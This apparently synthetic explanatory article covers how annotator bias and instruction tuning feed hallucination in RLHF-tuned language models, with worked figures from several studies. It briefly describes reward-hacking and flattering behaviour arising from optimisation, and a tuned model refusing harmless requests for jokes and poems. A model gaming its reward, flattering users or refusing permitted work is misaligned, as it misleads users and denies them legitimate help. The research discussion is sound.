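# Annotator bias and hallucination in instruction-tuned and RLHF-tuned language models, and their effect on alignment evaluation

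## How human judgements enter training and evaluation

Annotators, whose job is to judge text, shape much of the behaviour of large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write example answers, choose between pairs of answers and mark errors. Developers then train a model to produce more of what the annotators approved. Afterwards annotators, sometimes the same ones, judge the trained model, and their judgements go into the report on how helpful, safe and truthful it is.

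Annotator bias is a tendency of human judgements to err in one direction, for instance by favouring answers that sound confident. A hallucination is, roughly, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Annotator bias can increase hallucination because annotators often cannot check what they read. If they reward confident falsehoods, training will make the model produce more of them, and evaluators who rely on similar annotators may report the change as an improvement.

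### From raw text to a reward model

Developers first pretrain a network on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The network picks up grammar, facts and some reasoning, but it continues text rather than answering questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, followed by stray web text about governors, executive orders and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

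The first step of that further training is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. Annotators write example answers to prompts, called demonstrations, and the model learns to imitate them by the same next-token prediction as before. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, established this approach with InstructGPT, a tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, then tuned the model on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts.

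Annotators next compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Choosing is easier than writing, which is much of the method's appeal. Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe. Answer A states that ibuprofen is an ordinary painkiller with no effect on warfarin and tells the patient to take 400 mg every six hours with food. Answer B advises against combining the two without first asking whoever manages the warfarin, because ibuprofen can raise the risk of bleeding by an amount that depends on the patient's dose and history. Answer A is false and B is true, but an annotator without medical training may well prefer A because it is direct and names a dose, and mistake B's caution for evasion.

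Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. Annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, and since a ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to be preferred to the other answers shown, and all of them, including the chosen one, may be wrong.

Developers then fit a reward model, which predicts the annotators' choices by giving each answer a score. They usually take the instruction-tuned model and replace its output layer with one that yields a single number, r(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model: the probability that A is preferred to B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. In symbols:

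P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises a response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Fitting the reward model means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all comparisons, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 70 of 100 annotators choose the false answer, A, in the warfarin case, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in A's favour.

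This formula measures neither truth nor absolute quality, since adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing. The score gap between two dangerous answers is the same as the gap between two excellent ones if annotators split over each pair in the same proportion. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the demonstrations averaged zero, but this convention only sets the scale's zero point and doesn't measure whether the demonstrations were good.

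### Training against the score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. No annotator looks at these answers. The objective is the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over answers, and π_ref is the instruction-tuned model from which it started. E is the average over prompts x and over answers y that π produces. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those same answers, and equals zero when the two models are identical. The objective penalises this divergence because the reward model only approximates the annotators' judgements, and a model optimised too strongly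 for its score produces answers that score well without being good. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. A low β allows stronger optimisation, which can turn a slight bias in the comparisons into a large one in the model's answers. Ouyang and colleagues also added a term that rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text, because tuning had somewhat reduced its performance on public benchmarks.

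Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective but, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts it, "avoids explicitly learning the reward model". In the objective's exact solution, the tuned model's probability for an answer is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Any tuned model therefore implies a reward of β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so developers can put the implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Any errors or biases in the comparisons can therefore still affect the tuned model.

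Machines have since taken over much of the annotators' work. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert reports that stronger models now write most instruction-tuning data. Academic studies find AI feedback about as good as human comparisons, but the leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage. A human comparison costs from one dollar to more than ten, while one from a model costs less than a cent. Where a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code, developers can use that check as the reward, but no such program can check whether free-text advice about warfarin is sound. Models also do much of the scoring in evaluation, but people still have to supply the benchmarks and the ground truth.

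Lambert's book gives the rule of thumb that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. "Low" should be read as relative to AI feedback, because the book also lists biases that pass easily from human comparisons into the final model. These include preferences for long answers, certain formatting, and answers that flatter the user or repeat the user's opinions.

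### What counts as a hallucination

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides hallucinations into two kinds. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or has no basis in them, such as the claim that Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone. A faithfulness hallucination departs from what the user supplied. In one of the survey's examples, a summary places the source of the Nile in mountain ranges, although the original text puts it in the Great Lakes region.

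Faithfulness to a source and factual accuracy can conflict. Suppose a patient pastes in a leaflet that, through a misprint, calls ibuprofen safe with warfarin, and asks for a summary. If the model repeats the misprint, its summary is faithful to the leaflet but false. Silently correcting the misprint would make the summary true but no longer faithful. An evaluator therefore has to specify which standard applies before anyone marks an answer. The "hallucination" rate that Ouyang and colleagues report for InstructGPT measures how often outputs contain information absent from the input on tasks such as summarisation, so it cannot be compared with a rate for factual questions asked without a source.

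A wrong answer that carries a warning is a separate case. If a model replies that it thinks ibuprofen is fine but is not sure, and that the patient should ask a pharmacist, the claim is still false, but the patient has a reason to check it. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, count only confident errors as hallucinations and compare hedged errors to a doctor's hypothesis rather than a diagnosis. One reason they give is that if every error counts, a model can reduce its hallucination rate only by learning more or by abstaining (saying that it does not know or declining to answer). In their simulation, reducing errors from 25% to 5% through abstention meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. They add that a model that hedges everything doesn't help the reader tell which answers to doubt, so a warning deserves credit only if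 it appears where the model is less certain.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that 35% defined it as confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered its survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work.

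The hallucination rate depends considerably on which answers and errors an evaluator counts. If 60 of 100 answers are correct, 20 are wrong and stated as fact, 10 are wrong with a warning, and 10 are abstentions, the rate is 20% of all answers, or 22% of the 90 attempts. Counting the flagged errors as well raises it to 33% of attempts. Giving points only for correct answers creates another problem, because an abstention then scores no better than a falsehood. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations persist partly because most benchmarks reward guessing in this way.

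### Bias, slips and disagreement

Annotator bias is a systematic departure, in one direction, from the standard that annotators are supposed to apply. Random error has no consistent direction, so adding annotators averages it out. Suppose each annotator independently picks the wrong warfarin answer 20% of the time, through haste or a misread line. A majority of nine is then right 98% of the time. If instead A's confident tone sways all of them, so that each picks it 70% of the time, a majority of three chooses the false answer 78% of the time and a majority of nine chooses it 90% of the time. Adding annotators who share this bias only makes the wrong verdict look more reliable.

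Annotators can also disagree because their values differ. Even if they all know that ibuprofen raises the bleeding risk, they may differ over how much caution an answer owes an adult who asked a plain question, and a pharmacist has no special authority to settle that. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) draws on research in which disagreement reflects ambiguous wording or a plurality of values as well as mistakes, and in which majority voting can under-represent some social groups. A charge of bias therefore needs a standard to judge against. A reference label from someone with the expertise and time to look it up provides that standard for the drug interaction, but there may be none for the proper amount of caution.

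A vote for A does not show why the annotator chose it. The annotator may have missed the error, may dislike hedging and never have weighed the medical claim, or may have had no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often respond without holding an opinion, and report that the resulting inconsistency in two RLHF datasets is skewed in particular directions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that an annotator's judgements shift with working conditions. If either is right, developers cannot assume that inconsistencies in the data average out.

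### Grading with the judgement that trained the model

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, which is often taken to mean that it is helpful, honest and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues adopted these three criteria and had to find a way to measure each. Honesty was the hardest, because measuring it would require comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, and they saw no way to determine those beliefs. They measured truthfulness instead, and acknowledged that it captures only a small part of honesty. For harm, they first asked annotators whether an answer was potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the answer.

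| Criterion | What stood in for it in the InstructGPT evaluation | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Preference over a baseline model's answer; overall quality from 1 to 7 | Annotators |
| Honest | Invented information on tasks with a supplied text; truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions | Annotators |
| Harmless | Yes-or-no marks for sexual or violent content, slurs on protected groups and the like; toxicity scores | Annotators, and a program for some toxicity scores |

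Annotators supply nearly everything in the right-hand column, and for the main evaluations they came from the team that had produced the demonstrations and comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues took two precautions. They told annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. This helps only with annotators who noticed the falsehood in answer A and let it pass. They also brought in a second group of annotators who had not produced training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. This is decent evidence that the model had not just learned the quirks of 40 individuals. But the second group came from the same vendors, and if both groups tend to trust a confident tone, one would expect them to agree whether or not the answers are true.

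A hypothetical example shows how an error of this kind can look like an improvement. Before RLHF, a model answers questions like the warfarin one with a confident false answer half of the time and a cautious true answer the other half. After RLHF, it gives the false answer 80% of the time. If graders prefer the false answer in 70% of pairs where one answer is true and the other false, and choose at random otherwise, they will choose the tuned model's answer 56% of the time, a modest apparent gain. If they instead prefer the true answer in 90% of those mixed pairs, they will choose the tuned model's answer 38% of the time.

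## Writing example answers for instruction tuning

An accurate, carefully sourced demonstration can still teach a model to hallucinate. Suppose a prompt asks whether warfarin is safe with a rarely prescribed drug, and the annotator looks the pair up and correctly writes that they interact. The drug's name may have appeared only a few times in the pretraining data, leaving the model with no basis for the answer, but instruction tuning makes the annotator's words more probable anyway. The model may memorise this pair, but only the form of the answer, a flat statement about whether a drug interacts, carries over to other prompts.

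Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, put the argument in terms of probability ("behavior cloning" means training by imitation). Let h be a fact that the annotator has and the model lacks. The best imitation available to the model is then a mixture over the possible values of h:

P(answer) = Σ_h P(answer | h) · P(h)

Sampling from this mixture amounts to guessing h and then writing as confidently as an annotator who had looked it up. If 70% of the drugs in the demonstrations interact with warfarin, a model with no information about a new drug will write "they interact" 70% of the time and "they don't" 30%. It will be wrong in 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of cases. It won't write "I don't know", because no demonstration contains that answer.

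John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the same case about instruction tuning in an April 2023 lecture at UC Berkeley, which Berkeley News covered in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. The Decoder reports that his example was a question about the title of the Star Wars spin-off film about Han Solo. If the title never appeared in pretraining, the correct demonstration teaches the model to produce a title without knowing one. Schulman noted that the people who write demonstrations usually don't know what the model knows. He also predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to hallucinate more, for the same reason. This prediction matters more now that stronger models write most demonstrations.

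Nobody can find the fault by proofreading, because an answer that is harmless to a large model may harm a small one that has not learned the fact.

### What annotators' habits add

Annotators paid to answer a prompt will usually answer it, after looking things up if necessary. Instructions to put helpfulness first, like those Ouyang and colleagues gave, can strengthen this habit. Scoring rules that give no credit for abstaining also encourage them to answer.

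In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence of the result. They tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on answers that volunteers and other contributors had written for OASST1, a public collection of conversations. The tuned model declined only 4 of 500 requests for biographies, although evidence from Wikipedia supported only 36.0% of its claims. This measures the model's refusals rather than the annotators', but so few refusals are what one would expect if the demonstrations nearly always contain an answer.

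More complete answers add to the problem, because each extra detail may be missing from the model's stored knowledge. The OASST1 answers contain 18.5 claims on average, about 11.5 of which depend on stored knowledge. By Becker and colleagues' test, the untuned model could not recall about 2.4 of those 11.5. Around two-thirds of the answers contained at least one such claim.

An annotator who writes "I don't know" is reporting their own knowledge rather than the model's. If the model has already learned the fact, the example trains it to withhold the answer. Gao also describes this reverse case and considers it generally less dangerous than confident guessing.

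### Training on facts that the model lacks

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the conjecture on PaLM 2-S, then a mid-sized Google model. They used short factual questions drawn from the Wikidata database, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

They first had to establish what the model knew. For each question they gave the untuned model ten prompts, each with a different set of four worked examples. From every prompt they took the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, 170 answers in all. They sorted the facts into four categories:

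- **Highly known:** the most probable answer was right under all ten prompts.
- **Maybe known:** it was right under some of them.
- **Weakly known:** it was never right, but some of the random samples were.
- **Unknown:** none of the 170 answers was right. This was the case for 36% of the dataset.

They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested the tuned models on questions not in the training data. The models always answered, so the hallucination rate here is the share of test questions they got wrong.

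The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, leaving the unknown examples out of the training set made almost no difference. With 50 passes the model memorised everything, and accuracy fell. A linear formula accounts for 86% of the variation:

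accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each divided by the size of the training set. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them raises U from 0 to 0.5 and should lower accuracy by about 4 points. With such a training set, measured accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

The model lost accuracy even on facts it had known well. After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, it answered 55.8% of the highly known test questions correctly, compared with 98.4% after the same training on highly known facts. Accuracy also fell on types of question absent from the training data. For example, training on unknown facts about where places are could lower accuracy on questions about who founded what. Gekhman and colleagues took this as support for the view that the model had learned a general behaviour of answering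 without grounds.

### Guessing or forgetting

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the effect on newer open models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and attributes much of it to a different cause. In the main run, accuracy on known facts held out of training rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall when the model was trained only on known facts.

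Kaplan and colleagues favour interference as the explanation, in which a model represents similar things in similar ways, so storing a new fact disturbs related ones. A learned habit of guessing or a shortage of storage could also explain the result. To separate the three, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names spliced from real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both sorts completely, and both were equally new to it, so if guessing or storage were the cause, the spelling should hardly matter. But learning a million name-like places lowered accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, compared with at most 4 for a million identifiers.

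With 10,000 invented places, the loss also grew with their similarity to real cities in the untuned model's internal representations. It was 2.1 points for identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for two grades of partly scrambled names, and 10.3 for fully name-like ones.

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model's memory as a matrix that links a vector for each subject, k, to a vector for its answer, u. One training step on a new fact, with subject j and answer a, changes the score of a candidate answer y for an old subject h by

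Δs_y(h) = η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two vectors overlap strongly. The same lesson about Loc_fcfb46ee barely affects Milan.

The theory is only qualitative, and Kaplan and colleagues claim only that it predicts orderings. In it, forgetting rises with the number of new facts times their mean squared overlap with the old one. Applied to the measured similarities of 0.45 for identifiers and 0.71 for name-like places, this formula implies that a million identifiers should cause more forgetting than 10,000 name-like places, but they caused less.

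They define hallucination narrowly, as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before tuning. Their experiments therefore measure damage to existing knowledge, not guesses about things the model never knew. Under this definition, Gekhman and colleagues' result looks more like forgetting than learning to bluff, but this does not refute Gao's and Schulman's argument for questions beyond the model's knowledge. It is also unclear how far interference explains the spread to new types of question, since the invented facts all concerned which country a place is in.

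Changes to the training procedure can reduce forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, the parts of the network that pass information between words. The model learned the task but almost none of the new facts, and accuracy on the held-out known facts stayed at 93%. When the model should also learn the new facts, they recommend self-distillation, which freezes a copy of the model after light tuning and then penalises later training for moving the output probabilities away from the copy's. The penalty resembles the KL term in RLHF. It cut the accuracy loss from about 15 points to 2 while the model still learned the new facts.

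Ordinary instruction data may do less harm than these experiments suggest. After standard tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction set, accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below the untuned model's.

### Removing what the model cannot recall

Becker and colleagues changed the demonstrations instead. Their method, Recall Rewrite, works as follows:

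1. A stronger model, gpt-5-mini, splits each OASST1 answer into claims. It sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions and inferences from the prompt. From 3,467 answers this left 39,853 knowledge-dependent claims.
2. For each of these claims, gpt-5-mini writes five questions, and the untuned Qwen3-4B answers each question twice.
3. gpt-5-mini judges whether each of the ten answers implies the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. The claim counts as known if at least two questions drew an answer that implies it and at most two drew one that contradicts it.
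4. gpt-5-mini rewrites the demonstration without the unknown claims. If too little is left, it substitutes "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."
5. Becker and colleagues tune Qwen3-4B on the rewritten set, with the same settings as for the original.

Qwen3-4B recalled 79.4% of the knowledge-dependent claims. The other 8,199 came out, and 302 demonstrations became refusals.

The filter does not test whether a claim is true, so it can remove correct ones. One annotator correctly wrote that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. In all ten answers, the untuned model gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of total mass and energy, so the rewrite dropped the 85% figure and kept the rest of the explanation.

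The 79.4% figure depends heavily on the test, and falls to 53.6% if both answers to at least three questions must imply the claim. The probes also make mistakes. For example, the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596 was removed because three of the ten answers named the wrong city, even though nine gave the right year. Of the removed claims, 19.2% had no contradicting answers.

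Becker and colleagues compared Recall Rewrite with three other ways of fitting demonstrations to a model. FLAME replaces the annotator's answer with one from the untuned model, on the assumption that a model's own text stays within its knowledge. UNIT keeps the annotator's answer but cuts claims the model assigns a low probability. Evidence Rewrite, their own variant of FLAME, checks the untuned model's answer against Wikipedia and keeps only the supported claims. The table gives the results on 500 biographies. A claim counts as supported if a program finds that Wikipedia confirms it, and the supported share excludes refusals.

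| Demonstrations | Refusals | Supported claims | Supported share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OASST1 answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

FLAME probably failed here because an untuned model hallucinates too, and its false claims became training targets. UNIT kept nearly all the supported claims, while unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 6,100 (calculated from the shares in the table).

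Recall Rewrite has the highest supported share, partly because it declines the hard cases. On the 248 people whom both models described, the model trained on the original answers averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, a supported share of about 49%. Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false, or 56%. So roughly 12 points of the 20-point rise in the table come from dropping people about whom the model trained on the original answers was mostly wrong, and 8 come from better answers about the rest.

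FActScore, a common measure of factual accuracy, hides this difference. Becker and colleagues average the share of supported claims over all prompts and count each refusal as 100%, so a model that refused every prompt would score 100. On biographies, the score rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but 50.4 of the 76.4 points came from the 252 refusals.

### Why the refusals worked

Recall Rewrite both removes unknown claims and adds refusals, so the comparison above can't show which change matters. Becker and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with three training sets. Each set used the same prompts, with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed only in the share of knowledge-dependent claims that were known.

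| Known share in training | Refusals (of 500 biographies) | Supported claims | Supported share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The model in the bottom row trained on 302 refusals and still declined only 4 biographies, the same number as the model trained on the original answers. Apparently, demonstrations of refusing teach a model to abstain only if they coincide with gaps in its knowledge. When the ordinary answers also contain facts the model lacks, it can't use those gaps to tell which prompts to refuse. Interference between similar facts doesn't obviously predict this pattern, so the pattern is decent evidence that demonstrations teach guessing as well as cause forgetting.

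The gain appeared only when every knowledge-dependent claim was known. Raising the known share from none to half made almost no difference, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found a steady slope. This suggests that reducing the number of unknown claims without eliminating them may achieve little. But the experiment covers only three settings, one model and one dataset. The answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the fully known set and 12.6 in the fully unknown one.

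The number of refusals in the training data also matters. When Becker and colleagues kept the standard filter but included only 100 refusals, the model declined 66 biographies instead of 252, and the supported share was 43.9% instead of 56.2%.

### Choices in commissioning demonstrations

When annotators look up a fact for an answer, the simplest precaution is to put the source passage in the prompt, so the model can learn to answer from the passage rather than from memory. This suits a product that will supply sources when it is used. If the product won't supply them, the buyer has to find out what the base model knows before deciding what the answers may contain.

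Probing is cheap at small scale. Recall Rewrite cost $43.98 in model fees for the whole OASST1 set, about 1.3 cents per demonstration, which is far less than a human comparison costs. At that rate, a million demonstrations would cost nearly $13,000. Becker and colleagues think large training sets will need a cheaper approximation. Each new base model also needs its own probing, because the filter depends on what that model can recall.

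A buyer shouldn't keep only the facts that the model knows best. Gekhman and colleagues got their highest overall accuracy, 43.6%, by training on maybe-known facts, compared with 40.5% for highly known ones. The gain came mostly on test questions that the model had previously answered correctly only some of the time. Training on maybe-known facts may still cause some forgetting. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-7B on such facts, and 9% of its highly known facts became weakly known or unknown. For Llama 3 8B, 1% did. Some of the change was random variation between tests.

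Annotators should choose which questions to answer with "I don't know" based on what the model gets wrong, regardless of what they know themselves. In one experiment, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answer with "I don't know" in every training example that the model could not answer correctly before tuning. The tuned model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to 36%, while wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%.

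Someone should also read the refusals before training on them. Of the 302 that gpt-5-mini wrote for Recall Rewrite, 7 replaced answers from which it had removed no claims, including the answer to a small logic puzzle about pizza. Others replaced harmless replies to requests for a joke or a drawing of a cat. The tuned model later refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction following, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing.

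How strict to be depends on how much harm a false claim does compared with the good a true one does. On biographies, Recall Rewrite led to 2,500 fewer supported claims and about 7,000 fewer unsupported ones, so it is worth using if one false claim does more than about 0.36 times as much harm as one true claim does good. On WildHalu, a test that covers 500 entities from fields such as computing, finance and geography, the ordinary model was already right more often than on biographies. Recall Rewrite led to 1,902 fewer supported claims and about 1,300 fewer unsupported ones there, which raises the break-even ratio to about 1.5.

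This trade-off isn't fixed. Alibaba's own tuned version of the 4B model declined 243 of the biographies and still produced 6,100 supported claims, at a supported share of 60.5%, though it had far more training and different data. A buyer comparing suppliers should therefore ask for the number of refusals, the number of supported claims and the supported share. It also helps to check what the model refused. On biographies, only 1 of Recall Rewrite's 252 refusals concerned a person about whom the ordinary model had been mostly right. On WildHalu, 8 of 55 refusals concerned topics the ordinary model had been mostly right about, including Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots, about which it had made 21 claims, all supported.

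## Checking whether annotators' preferences are stable and whose they are

A buyer can check the text of a demonstration against a source or against what the model knows. A comparison records only the annotator's choice, not the reason for it, but an evaluator can find out more by asking again with one thing changed.

| Change | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the item later | Slips, haste, choices with no opinion behind them | An error that the annotator makes every time |
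| Reword it, keeping the meaning | Judgements that hang on particular words | Errors that survive rewording |
| Swap the order of the two answers | A habit of picking the first or the second | Any pull from the answer itself, such as a confident tone |
| Ask a different group of annotators | Judgements that depend on who was hired | Errors that all the groups share, and which group is right |
| Give different instructions | Judgements that the instructions produced | Which version measures the right thing |

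Public RLHF datasets rarely let researchers check even whether an annotator's preferences are stable because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, the same person hardly ever judges the same output twice.

### Repeating an item

An annotator who prefers one of two answers but picks the other one by mistake 10% of the time will, on average, agree with herself in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of repeated judgments. If she makes this mistake 30% of the time, her self-agreement falls to 58%, close to the 50% expected from random choice. But an annotator who always picks the confident answer, even when it is wrong, agrees with herself 100% of the time, so the most misleading annotator can have the highest self-agreement.

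Ghafouri and colleagues looked for reversals in PRISM, a public dataset in which about 1,300 people from more than ten countries scored chatbots' answers in their own conversations. They found 44 cases in which one person gave an identical exchange two scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored a greeting and the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored an accurate explanation of the rules on burying a geocache at 89 and then at 15.

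Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to what survey researchers call non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no opinion but feel they should give one. The idea goes back to a 1964 study by Converse, in which people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly random replies. They classed another 14 cases as preferences that the annotator made up on the spot. For instance, one person rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it looked balanced on one day and evasive on another. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one like a real but unsettled opinion.

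These labels are the researchers' interpretations of what annotators were thinking, and inattention could explain many of the same scores. The 44 cases also can't show how common reversals are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for differing by at least 15 points. Their broader count for PRISM, 136 inconsistent pairs among 683 similar ones, is harder to interpret because only 65 of the 136 involved the same response, and scoring two different responses differently isn't inconsistent.

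Including repeats from the start costs little. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that the annotator is less likely to remember the first answer. In their example, five annotators make 2,000 judgements each at $0.50, and repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. With the resulting 100 repeats per annotator, a self-agreement rate of around 80% can be measured to within about 8 percentage points. Their minimum of 15 to 20 repeats looks too low for judging individuals, since the margin with 20 is about 18 points.

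### Changing the wording and the order

The evidence on wording comes from *PluriHarms*, a dataset that Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built to study disagreement. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, ranging from harmless to plainly harmful, and selected 150, mostly borderline ones, so disagreement should be more common than in a typical safety dataset. The same 100 people rated all 150 for harm, from 0 to 100.

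Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts in it and judged three of the pairs equivalent in meaning.

| Subject of the equivalent prompts | Average harm rating of each version | Annotators whose two ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
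| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, 47 of 281 pairs of ratings (16.7%) differed by more than 30 points. Large differences were about equally common on the security and reactor prompts. On the security prompts, the differences ran in both directions and nearly cancelled out in the average, so a larger panel would give a usable figure. On the reactor prompts, however, one wording scored 15 points lower than the other, and adding annotators would only confirm that gap.

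Part of that gap may be legitimate, though. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. In one of them, the first prompt asks how to increase a reactor's reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the second asks how to maximise its power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. An annotator could reasonably find the first more sinister. On the four pairs where the researcher thought one prompt was clearly worse, 7.9% of annotators rated that prompt more than 15 points less harmful than the other. Seven pairs are too few to show how sensitive harm ratings are in general. In a follow-up survey, about 13% of participants changed their scores with the wording, but that was only two people out of 15.

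The effect of answer order is easier to test, but a simple count of choices can mislead. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students judged 720 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset. They chose the first response 43% of the time and the second 37%, with no preference in the remaining 20%. The first responses were probably better, which would explain the gap without a bias towards the first position. When the same students rated each response separately, they also gave the top mark more often to the ones listed first (23% against 16%).

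Showing annotators each pair of responses in both orders separates the effect of position from that of quality. Suppose an annotator judges 100 pairs, once in each order, and picks the same response both times in 70 of them. In 24 pairs she picks whichever response comes first both times, and in the other 6 she picks whichever comes second. If those 30 inconsistencies were random slips, they should split roughly evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 700 tries.

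Many evaluators randomise the order in which responses are shown. This stops annotators' position bias from favouring one model overall, but each choice based on position still adds noise and pulls the measured preference towards 50%.

### Whether to remove inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues tested how removing less consistent annotators affects the harm labels in PluriHarms. The dataset has no repeated prompts, so they measured consistency indirectly. They compared how much each annotator's ratings varied across prompts about the same type of harm with how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the other half.

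They then drew five annotators at a time and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix gives lower figures. Of 150 prompts, 17 (11%) changed label when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted, and 11 (7%) when only the less consistent half did. Only the sum of the two comes near 18.6%. A random half of the annotators would be a useful comparison, since close votes would sometimes flip there too.

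PluriHarms deliberately varies how serious the prompts on a topic are, so the indirect measure can also count a consistent annotator as inconsistent. A strict annotator who rates nearly every prompt about child safety between 90 and 100 varies little within that topic, while a lenient one who gives the milder prompts 20 and the serious ones 90 varies a lot, although he might give exactly the same ratings next week. Some of the link between inconsistency and leniency may therefore come from how people use the scale.

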